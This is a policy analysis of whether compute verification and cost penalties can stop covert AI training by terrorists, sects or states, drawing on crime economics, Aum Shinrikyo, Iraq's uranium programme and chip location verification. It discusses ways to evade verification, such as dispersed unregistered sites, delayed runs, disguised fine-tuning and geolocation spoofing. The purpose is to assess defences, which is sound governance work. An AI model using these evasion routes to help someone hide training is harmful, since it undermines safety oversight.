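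Better low-communication methods could weaken the limits even for large models. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* says that training across separate data centres has matured rapidly since 2023. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite work from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar results. They call the long-term usefulness of Fixed Set "increasingly questionable" and would use it only alongside measures that track or limit total computing. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and think new methods probably won't close the gap between gradients and tokens. Both views could be right, since the gap could persist but become too small to deter anyone. O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication methods to weaken location checks and operating licences less, because these don't depend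 on how chips are connected.

A network limit also works only where the verifier can install it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that spreading a run of 10^25 FLOP over small unregistered sites costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. Even a cap that made training in a data centre hundreds of times more expensive would not stop an evader with access to enough hidden compute, who would use the unregistered sites instead.

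## When a cost penalty stops an actor and when it does not

A cost multiplier can stop a hidden training run by making it no longer worth the cost to the actor or by leaving the actor unable to finish it. Whether the run is worth the cost depends on what the actor wants, while the ability to finish depends on the actor's money, time and ability to stay hidden. The July 2026 post concerns people who care little about the price, so cost-based verification can restrain them only by making them unable to finish the run.

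### Two decision rules

A company that considers secretly training a forbidden model for profit will go ahead only if

V − mC − pF > 0,

where V is the value of the finished model, m is the cost multiplier, C is the normal cost of the run, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the sanction, including lost business. Suppose the model is worth $10 million, the run normally costs $1.4 million, and the company sees a 10% chance of a $20 million sanction. If hiding the run cost nothing extra, the company would expect to gain $6.6 million. With a multiplier of three, it would expect $3.8 million. The gain disappears at a multiplier of about 5.7, and above that the company will leave the run alone even if it has plenty of money.

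The cost multiplier can matter more to a company than the legal penalty. Rahman gives the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 as $1 million, while a run at that law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the prices used below. Doubling the cost of such a run would add another $140 million, far more than the fine.

A misuse actor, meaning someone who wants the model for the harm it can do, has no revenue to set against the cost. That actor goes ahead if

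mC ≤ B and mT ≤ D,

where B is the budget, T is the normal length of the run on the chips available, and D is the time left before the model must be ready. The sanction no longer appears. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or to be hunted for it afterwards, loses little more from a fine for illegal training.

Detection can still stop this actor's training run, but only if it happens before the model is finished. Shavit's after-the-fact inspections do not guarantee that. Even timely detection achieves little unless someone can seize the chips and every saved copy of the partly trained weights.

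The company's rule is a simplified version of an economic model of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. In this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and explaining their behaviour requires no special psychology. Becker counted an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", so revenge or ideology can be part of V. A misuse actor is someone whose V is so large that they would exhaust their budget before they stopped finding the run worthwhile.

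Becker's comparison with other activities also applies to people who don't care about money for its own sake. A high enough penalty might lead a group with $140 million to spend it on other weapons instead. Compute verification would then have worked, but the group's intended victims would not necessarily be safer.

The difference between the two rules affects how a regulator should spend its money. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty pF, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. A regulator could deter some companies with rare inspections and ruinous fines. The same policy would be nearly useless against misuse actors, because a larger penalty cannot make up for a small chance of being caught.

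### The Goldfinger attack

Bitcoin has a similar weakness. Its miners maintain the record of transactions by spending computing power on puzzles, and they earn new coins in return. Anyone who controls more than half of that computing power can decide which transactions count. An ordinary thief has little reason to buy that much, because an attack would destroy confidence in the currency and make the stolen coins worthless.

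*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) pointed out that this protection fails against someone who gains from the collapse itself. The paper called this a Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive to raise the value of his own gold. The attacker could be a government trying to stop illegal trade, a protest movement, or a speculator who has bet on a fall in the price.

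In their model, the currency's holders first decide how much to pay for mining, and the attacker can then destroy the currency by spending more. The currency survives only if the holders pay at least as much as its destruction is worth to the attacker. The holders cannot justify paying that much if destroying the currency is worth more to the attacker than saving it is worth to them.

The defence is harder when holders don't know how much the attacker would gain. Suppose the currency is worth $100 million, and the attacker could value its destruction at anything from zero to $200 million, with every figure equally likely. The holders' best choice is to pay $50 million for mining, which gives the currency only a 25% chance of surviving. Kroll and colleagues add that an attacker might succeed by bluffing, since a believable threat could scare holders away.

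A verifier who relies on price alone faces the same problem. Hiding the run must cost more than the planned harm is worth to the person planning it, and there may be no such price. The verifier has one advantage over Bitcoin's holders, who pay for their entire defence, because the evader pays most of the penalty for hiding. But the verifier cannot raise the multiplier freely, because permitted work must still run at a tolerable speed.

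In the model, the attacker can always find the money, which is unrealistic. Kroll and colleagues judge that governments are the most plausible real attackers and that a protest movement probably could not gather the resources. The cost would not deter protesters, given their motive, but they would still be unable to pay it.

### What the penalty does to one training run

Consider a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s. Assume that each chip achieves 40% of its rated 989 trillion operations per second, slightly less than in the earlier tables, and rents for $2 an hour. The run takes

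10^24 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

and costs $1.4 million. The table shows how a penalty changes this.

| Cost multiplier | Rental cost | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 million | 29 days | 80 |
| 3 | $4.2 million | 88 days | 240 |
| 10 | $14 million | 10 months | 800 |
| 100 | $140 million | 8 years | 8,000 |
| 350 | $490 million | 28 years | 28,000 |

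These multipliers are illustrative, and not all of them apply to a run of this size. The multiplier of 3 is close to the measured penalties for disguising training from a monitor. The multipliers of 100 and 350 come from network limits on much larger models and would not apply to a run that fits inside one pod. The multiplier for moving a run of this size to small unregistered sites is only about 1.3 in Rahman's simulation.

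A threefold cost penalty adds $2.8 million to the run and excludes only groups that could barely afford it without the penalty. A hundredfold penalty adds nearly $140 million and would exclude many more.

An evader who is willing to wait can reduce that bill by buying chips instead of renting them. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, or about $50,000 with its share of the servers and networking, so 1,000 chips would cost about $50 million. Renting them for eight years would cost $140 million. The owner also has to pay for electricity, repairs and a building, but each extra year still costs an owner much less than a renter. So the post is right that an actor who can wait needs less money, provided the chips last and nobody finds them.

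### The risk of a long run

If the chance of discovery is h every month, a run of n months finishes undiscovered with probability

(1 − h)^n.

If the chance of detection is 5% a month, a one-month training run stretched to three months has an 86% chance of finishing undetected, and one stretched to 100 months has a 0.6% chance. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the chance of staying hidden shrinks exponentially, so a rich and patient evader may be detected before running out of money.

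| Monthly chance of discovery | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, think terrorists are unlikely to wait very long before striking, because they risk discovery while they build up their capabilities. But they also trace the preparations for the 11 September 2001 attacks back to 1996. If the risk of discovery were 5% a month, only about one plot in 22 would stay hidden for five years, whereas at 1% more than half would. The 2001 plot shows that some groups can keep a secret for years, but one successful plot is weak evidence about the average, and its members did not have to hide a room full of hot machines.

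The formula also assumes that each month brings a new chance of discovery. This is reasonable for informants, suspicious suppliers and surprise inspections, but less so for an automatic monitor, which may keep missing the same disguise, as in Kimpson and colleagues' data-centre simulation. A verifier who wants the chance of catching an evader to grow over time therefore needs several kinds of evidence, including some from people.

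Hardware failures create some of these opportunities. Rahman cites Meta, which recorded one failure for every 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the open run in the example would have about 14 failures and the hundredfold version about 1,400. Many of those would require a spare part or a technician, and each delivery or visit could attract attention.

An evader can shorten the run by using more chips, but a larger operation is easier to notice. If the monthly risk of detection grows in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips for one month are as risky as 1,000 chips for 100 months. If it grows only with the square root of the number of chips, the faster run has about a 60% chance of finishing instead of 0.6%. Nobody has measured how the risk grows with the number of chips. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to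 favor long runs because a fast operation needs more sites and more money at once.

### Waiting before the run starts

An evader can also wait before buying any chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that training runs of large models were unlikely to last more than 14 to 15 months, because developers who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake a longer run. If only the chips improved, the limit would be about three and a half years.

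Rahman has updated the calculation, in which the longest worthwhile run is

1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency, and of spending on AI. At current rates the limit is about 4.5 months. Rahman estimates that it would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three.

A misuse actor who isn't racing anyone can ignore the growth in spending. Rahman's current figures for the other two are a 1.37-fold improvement in chips each year and a threefold improvement in algorithms. The limit is then

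1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years,

or about eight and a half months. An evader facing the eight-year run in the table would therefore do better not to start it yet. After waiting about 21 months, the same money would pay for an equally capable model in eight and a half months of training, so the whole project would take about 2.4 years. By the same calculation, the 28-year run shrinks to about 3.3 years.

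Delay also reduces the risk of discovery, since an evader without chips has little to hide. If the risk is 5% a month and applies only during training, delay raises the chance of completing the eight-year project undiscovered from under 1% to about 65%. This is the best case for the evader. It assumes that the evader can still buy better chips, that new algorithms become public, and that the verifier's multiplier doesn't rise.

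Slower technical progress would make delay much less useful. In Rahman's treaty scenario, chips improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%. The eight-year project would then still take about five years, including more than two years of training, and its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 26%. The restrictions on algorithm research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore help preserve the cost penalty as well as the compute threshold.

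How long an actor can wait depends partly on whether, and how soon, its model would become less useful as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect developers with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their stronger models to prepare countermeasures. This seems plausible for software flaws, which defenders can often patch quickly. It is less reassuring for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes time to manufacture and distribute even after someone has designed it.

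### Punishment, denial and accomplices

The post treats actors without a profit motive as impossible to deter. Trager and Zagorcheva dispute a similar claim about terrorists. They distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens something an actor values, from deterrence by denial, which makes success seem too costly or too unlikely to be worth an attempt.

Punishment fails in one case, when a group will run any risk for its goals and its preferences are exactly opposed to the state's. No outcome then exists that both sides would accept in place of all-out conflict. Trager and Zagorcheva think few groups fit this description. They counted only parts of the al-Qaida network as fitting it from the viewpoint of the United States in 2005.

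Many other groups have political aims that a state can threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its goals and made clear that they could withdraw these concessions if the group cooperated with al-Qaida. Such a group may not care about the price of chips, but it still has a lot to lose politically.

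Denial can work even on people who are willing to die, because they may not want to waste their lives on a plan that will probably fail. A group that believed it had a 0.6% chance of completing a training run would have good reason to try something else, but it might switch to a less protected target. Trager and Zagorcheva note that terrorists attacked the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they thought these were easier targets than better-secured facilities elsewhere. Similarly, a group trying to train an AI model might move to chips that nobody monitors.

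Aarne and Petrie are more pessimistic about verification by itself. Their proposed technology, flexHEG, would add a secure processor to AI chips that could either report on how people use them or restrict that use. If it only reports, it cannot physically stop a violation or make the operator hand over the evidence. The operator complies for fear of penalties from outside the chip, such as sanctions or a ban on further chip sales. Aarne and Petrie point out that the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to such pressure.

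They nevertheless expect verification to help indirectly, by deterring legitimate buyers from reselling chips illegally. A misuse actor may depend on dealers, landlords, technicians and donors, many of whom weigh their gain against the risk of punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva make the same point about terrorist financiers, who are sometimes less committed than the attackers. They also recommend intervening early in a plot, when success is still uncertain and a smaller threat may be enough. For a verifier, that means looking for suspicious purchases before training begins.

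States pursuing power are a different case, because detection may not end their training. Nobody can simply walk in and switch off a government's data centre. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development, and assume that if one is caught cheating, the other abandons the agreement too. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. It is stable if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1,

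where U is the value of winning the resulting race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the cheater wins.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie argue that rapid detection would keep that chance near 50%. The model leaves out the cost of training, but a multiplier can still help by slowing the secret project, which gives the rival more time to notice and catch up.

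A more ambitious state would be harder to restrain. If it valued winning at 3, the agreement would hold only if its chance of winning was below 37%, so even immediate detection would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a shared catastrophe, which can make cheating look less attractive than it is.

The post is right that indifference to price removes one kind of deterrence, but money, time and the risk of exposure still limit such an actor. The larger the penalty, the tighter those limits. At a roughly threefold penalty, the post's pessimistic conclusion seems justified for anyone with a few million dollars and access to the chips. No one has yet shown how to impose a hundredfold penalty on such a small training run. A penalty of that size would be a serious obstacle even to a determined group, although a patient one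 could wait for better technology to reduce it.

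## Who these actors are and what they would need to train

A lone attacker, a rich sect and a government have very different amounts of money and time, and they may want different models. Matching the leading AI companies would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, before any added cost of hiding the training. Adapting a published model can cost less than $100, and would still be affordable if hiding it made it a hundred times more expensive.

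### Individuals and small groups

Most terrorist groups have been small. Hoffman (2000), in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*, put the Japanese Red Army and Germany's Red Army Faction at no more than 20 to 30 hard-core members each. Even the Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA could call on only about 200 to 400 people for violence. Hoffman also found that terrorists kept to guns and bombs, which they had mastered and expected to work.

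Attacks with chemical or biological substances have been rare and usually minor. *Ataxia* (Smithson and Levy, 2000), a study for the Stimson Center, cites a database of 126 such incidents worldwide between 1975 and mid-2000. In 96% of them, the attackers killed or injured three people or fewer, and the deadliest attack killed 19.

These figures are about 25 years old and predate modern AI, but they still suggest that a typical small group would look for something cheap and familiar, unlike secretly training a large model.

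If such a group raised $100,000, it could buy about 7 × 10^22 FLOP of training at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, or about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP if hiding the training tripled its cost. Both amounts are far below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the group could not afford to train a model that large even without hiding it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more money. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had 11,400 members, 35 facilities and 20 businesses, according to *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), from Japan's Ministry of Justice. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported a Japanese government estimate that the sect's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, or about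 $1 billion. Members handed over their possessions, and the sect also made money from noodle shops, computer stores and extortion.

Aum spent much less on weapons than its wealth might suggest. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the figure at "millions of dollars". The Senate inquiry repeated press reports that Aum had paid more than $400 million to foreign companies in three years, but nearly all of it went to computer companies, including about $300 million for computers and parts from Taiwan. A sect with a similar business today could import AI chips without looking unusual.

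Aum carried out two major attacks with sarin, a nerve agent. The attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people and injured about 140, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, and another victim died of the after-effects in 2020.

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. Bleek draws on a study based on interviews with leading members, including some on death row, and concludes that Aum probably never obtained a harmful strain. Even with one, it would have struggled at every later stage. The head of the programme had done doctoral research on viruses but lacked the tacit knowledge of bacteria that people acquire by working with them. Smithson and Levy call the programme "a serial flop" and point out that governments have needed hundreds or even thousands of leading scientists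 to develop weapons capable of mass killing.

Bad management added to Aum's problems. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied its chemical and nuclear efforts, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and erratic leaders. Members researched earthquake machines and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium.

Aum had the money that the July 2026 post assumes, but not the patience. It repeatedly sprayed material without evidence that the material was dangerous, and Bleek writes that short attention spans marked its procurement. A group like that might well abandon a training run that needed years of careful maintenance.

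Aum's history also shows how unpredictable the risk of discovery can be, because an unrelated inquiry set back its biological programme more than direct evidence did. In 1990, police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a raid, the sect dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police did not know about them. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

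A modest compute penalty would not have priced Aum out of training a model. Its reported assets were about $1 billion. Even a tenfold penalty on the earlier run of 10^24 FLOP would raise the cost to $14 million, which a determined sect of that size could afford. A hundredfold penalty would raise it to $140 million, about a seventh of Aum's assets, and some of those were land and buildings, which are hard to sell quickly without attracting questions.

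### Iraq's inefficient route to enriched uranium

A state can be richer and more patient. In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the rare type of atom that nuclear weapons need. One of its main methods was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to sort atoms by weight. The United States had used this method during the Second World War but largely abandoned it afterwards because it needed so much electricity and labour. By the 1980s, specialists widely considered it obsolete.

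For Iraq, the old method's advantages offset its inefficiency. The United States had declassified much of the science, Iraqi factories could make many of the parts, and export controls focused on newer methods. Iraq accepted much higher costs in exchange for a project it could pursue mostly at home and that few people were looking for.

The concealment worked for most of a decade. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while secret research went on in other buildings there. Western intelligence agencies also missed the scale of the programme. Inspectors uncovered it in mid-1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, with help from a defector's account.

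A verifier of AI training could make the same mistake by searching only for efficient operations. An evader might spread a run over many small sites or use old chips that no company would choose for the job. In response to the Iraqi case, the agency's members agreed in 1997 to stronger inspection powers that cover undeclared activities. The equivalent for AI would be to search for hidden compute as well as monitor known data centres.

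But the penalty did hurt Iraq. By January 1991, when coalition aircraft bombed the main separation plant, only a small part of the planned machinery was working, and Iraq had produced far too little enriched uranium for a weapon. A faster method might have succeeded before the war. Iraq was also pursuing a more modern method, so nobody can say how long the programme would otherwise have taken. The case supports the post's claim that some actors will pay and wait, but it also shows that a long wait leaves more time for the programme to be disrupted.

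### How much compute a misuse actor needs

The most demanding option is to train a general-purpose model as capable as the best ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Today's leading models probably used more. Renting chips for even Grok 4's training compute would cost about $700 million, which is most of what Aum owned, and a threefold penalty would raise the cost to $2.1 billion. A covert project on this scale is realistic only for a state or a very large company.

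However, someone planning an attack needs only a model that is good enough for the purpose, not the best one. That could be a narrow scientific model trained on data such as protein or gene sequences. The US government recognised this possibility in its 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with a general threshold of 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

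Some narrow models need even less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a figure of 10^20 FLOP for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which is about three days' work for one H100. Newer biological models took much more compute. ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took about 10^24 FLOP, and Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model, took about twice that.

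Pilz and colleagues warn that such tools could help people develop biological weapons. But a model that improves a design is most useful to someone who can make and test that design, and Aum failed at much more basic laboratory work. Narrow models therefore seem more dangerous when used by a state programme or a skilled scientist than by an amateur group.

The cheapest kind of training starts with a model whose weights are public. Its original developer has already paid for most of the computation, and the new user only adjusts the result. The amount of training compute is roughly

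6 × parameters × tokens.

The factor of six covers the forward and backward passes. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, would therefore take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 30 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. The rental bill would be about $60. A larger dataset would cost more, and so would reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate many answers. But the cost could rise a thousandfold and still be far below that of training a frontier model.

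The table compares these options at the chip speed and rental price used earlier.

| Training project | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost without a penalty | H100s and time | Effect of cost penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | 160,000 for 90 days | Strong |
| General model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | 1,300 for 90 days | Moderate |
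| Biological model on the scale of ESM3 | 10^24 | $1.4 million | 330 for 90 days | Moderate |
| Biological model at the 2023 order's threshold | 10^23 | $140,000 | 16 for 6 months | Weak |
| Protein model on the scale of AlphaFold | 10^20 | $140 | 1 for 3 days | Negligible |
| Fine-tuning in the example above | 4 × 10^19 | $60 | 1 for 30 hours | Negligible |

The last column is a judgement about current proposals. Network limits could seriously obstruct a frontier-scale run, but they do not apply within one of Lucid's 72-chip racks. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take only about five months in one of these racks, though a chip monitor might still detect it. A run of 10^23 FLOP would fit in a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

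Light fine-tuning was also the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier most often missed. The verifier has few chances to inspect a 30-hour job, whereas a frontier run lasts for months.

Governments cannot solve this by lowering the thresholds, because a limit low enough to stop criminals would stop many legitimate users first. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing needed for digital crimes such as disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with deepfakes. Ten V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2017, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign studied. Ordinary jobs in business and research, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, needed more computing than any of the crimes.

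Puri's results cover online harm rather than weapons. They depend on the assumption that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, which Puri accepts nobody has fully shown. The crimes also require inference rather than training, so a perfect detector of training would not affect them.

### Why the requirement keeps falling

Pilz and colleagues combine the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms in a measure they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

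They distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, where everyone can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead, while their earlier capabilities spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals.

The access effect steadily weakens a fixed cost penalty. Rahman's current growth rates for chips and algorithms together imply that the cost of a given capability falls about 4.1-fold a year. A multiplier of m then loses its effect on the price after

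ln m / ln 4.1 years.

A threefold penalty lasts about nine months, a tenfold penalty about 20 months, and a hundredfold penalty about three years and four months. After that, hidden training costs no more than open training did when the verifier introduced the penalty. To keep the same capability out of reach, the verifier would have to quadruple the multiplier every year, and no proposal comes close to achieving that.

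The performance effect offers some protection because it gives the biggest developers stronger models for the kind of defence that Aarne and Petrie expect. But Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Models are also getting easier to run. Puri examined more than 5,000 public models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The size needed for an average score of 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. These were modest models (the best scored only 52%), and Puri warns that developers may have tuned some of them to the tests. The trend still matters to a verifier because a smaller model needs fewer chips and may run on hardware that no registry would cover.

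### Downloading instead of training

Pilz and colleagues simplify their analysis by assuming that people can use only the models they train themselves. But when a model's weights are public, anyone can download and use it, including people who could never afford to train it.

The best open-weight models are now close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

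This makes covert training look like a poor choice for most misuse actors. In the earlier example, a hundredfold penalty stretched a run on 1,000 chips to eight years. If the present gap persists, an actor who wants the abilities of today's best closed models could instead wait about three months for a public model to match them. That actor would need no secret cluster and leave no training run to detect.

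Running a large public model still takes substantial hardware, but not enough to attract attention. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Thirteen H100s together have that much memory, and 16 would leave some room for the working data. The draft treaty would therefore allow someone to run such a model on an unmonitored cluster. Renting the chips for a few days would be cheaper than buying them.

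Criminals also have reason to download a model because a company that serves one over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. On a private machine, no provider is responsible for how the model is used, and the user can try to train away its refusals. Puri notes that OpenAI's decision to shut down accounts used for cyberattacks makes offline models more attractive.

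Public weights do not make every dangerous capability available. An average benchmark score may be a poor guide to a model's knowledge of a particular branch of biology, and developers can remove hazardous material from the training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But a developer may overlook a dangerous capability that users discover later, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and by then the weights cannot be recalled.

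Training a strong public model still takes a large cluster, and the developer is usually a company with a business to protect. Compute verification could therefore restrain misuse indirectly, by holding that company to rules on what it may train or publish. This would not help with models already released, and it would work only if the main developers' home countries took part.

### Whether a capable model is enough

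Aum's failures suggest that attackers need more than access to information. Aum's scientists could read published research, but they lacked practical skill and good judgement. The danger from a public model therefore depends partly on whether its advice can replace laboratory experience.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

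The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

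The participants also differed from the people who would worry a verifier most. A sect like Aum could assign several scientists to the work for years, and a state could hire hundreds. People with some scientific training may gain more from an AI because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer, but they may also need the help less. A trial with novices cannot show which effect is larger.

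Models have improved considerably since that trial. In its September 2026 system card (a published report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns existing weapons. In November, the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

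Reaching the lower threshold means that the developer considers the risk serious enough to warrant safeguards, not that a novice could now build a weapon. The developer can maintain those safeguards only while it controls access to the model. If public models are also about three months behind in biology, one with abilities similar to Opus 5.5's could appear around the end of 2026, and its users could run it without those safeguards.

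## Location verification: what it can show about a chip

The checks described so far are unlikely to affect someone who fine-tunes a public model on one rented chip. Training a larger model still takes hundreds of chips, however, and location verification is a technical way to check roughly where each chip is. The July 2026 post lists it among the few measures that might work on people who ignore cost. It relies on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light, however much someone spends.

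Location verification was designed to detect chip smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, gives an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. A check that can tell whether a chip is in Tokyo or Shanghai would help export officials a great deal, but it is less clear how much it would help stop a secret training run.

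### How a delay limits the distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) advises against relying on a GPS receiver in the chip to report its position. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals often don't reach inside data centres. Methods that use nearby phone masts, wifi networks or internet addresses are no safer. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

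IAPS prefers to time the chip's answer to a message, in three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how much time has passed.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time. The message therefore has to travel to the key and back, which limits how far away the key can be:

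distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is within

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

of the server. Any time the chip spends on signing makes this limit looser, never tighter.

IAPS illustrates the method with real internet delays to a server in Osaka. Suppose a Japanese company buys a chip and says it is in Tokyo. The table compares an honest company with one that has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The last column uses the speed of light in a vacuum.

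| Where the chip really is | Round trip to Osaka | Farthest it could be, at fibre speed | Farthest it could be, at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Assuming signals travel at fibre speed, the short delay shows that the Tokyo chip is very unlikely to be in China. The long delay shows only that the other chip could be in China, since a 4,848 km radius around Osaka covers most of East Asia. This gives an official a reason to investigate.

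Radio and laser links can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a chip could be farther away than the fibre limit suggests. IAPS thinks that exploiting this would take a lot of effort and might not work, since switching between fibre and another medium also takes time. A cautious verifier could base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but many chips that are in their declared locations would then fail the check. For example, the Tokyo chip's limit would grow to 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS tried this stricter rule on real delays and suspects that it would fail to clear correctly declared chips in perhaps more than half of cases. Placing a server closer to the chip would reduce the problem.

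### Why it proves only nearness

Timing a chip's answer to a server can prove that the chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. An answer cannot arrive sooner than a signal can travel, so a fast enough answer must come from a nearby chip. A private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, but light moves no faster in private fibre. A slow answer may also come from a nearby chip, because the operator can always delay it or send it by a longer route.

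IAPS recommends a fixed time limit for a chip to respond. If the chip takes longer, the verifier treats it as possibly diverted, whatever explanation the operator gives for the delay. The operator then has to show that the chip is somewhere permitted.

Working out a chip's actual position is much harder. Internet delays are a poor guide to distance. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Researchers have brought the typical error below 10 km by using many well-placed servers, but this work mostly ignores deliberate interference. In one experiment that IAPS cites, attackers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of going undetected. In another, they moved it by about 700 km after taking control of a third of the servers.

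Poor precision matters less for export controls than for limits on training. A verifier with a server in Gdansk, Poland, could rule out Kaliningrad, Russia, about 100 km away, if the chip responded within 1 ms. But IAPS considers it impractical to detect large clusters of chips when the error is more than several kilometres. A verifier who could reliably identify a chip's country still could not tell from that whether someone had broken the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster.

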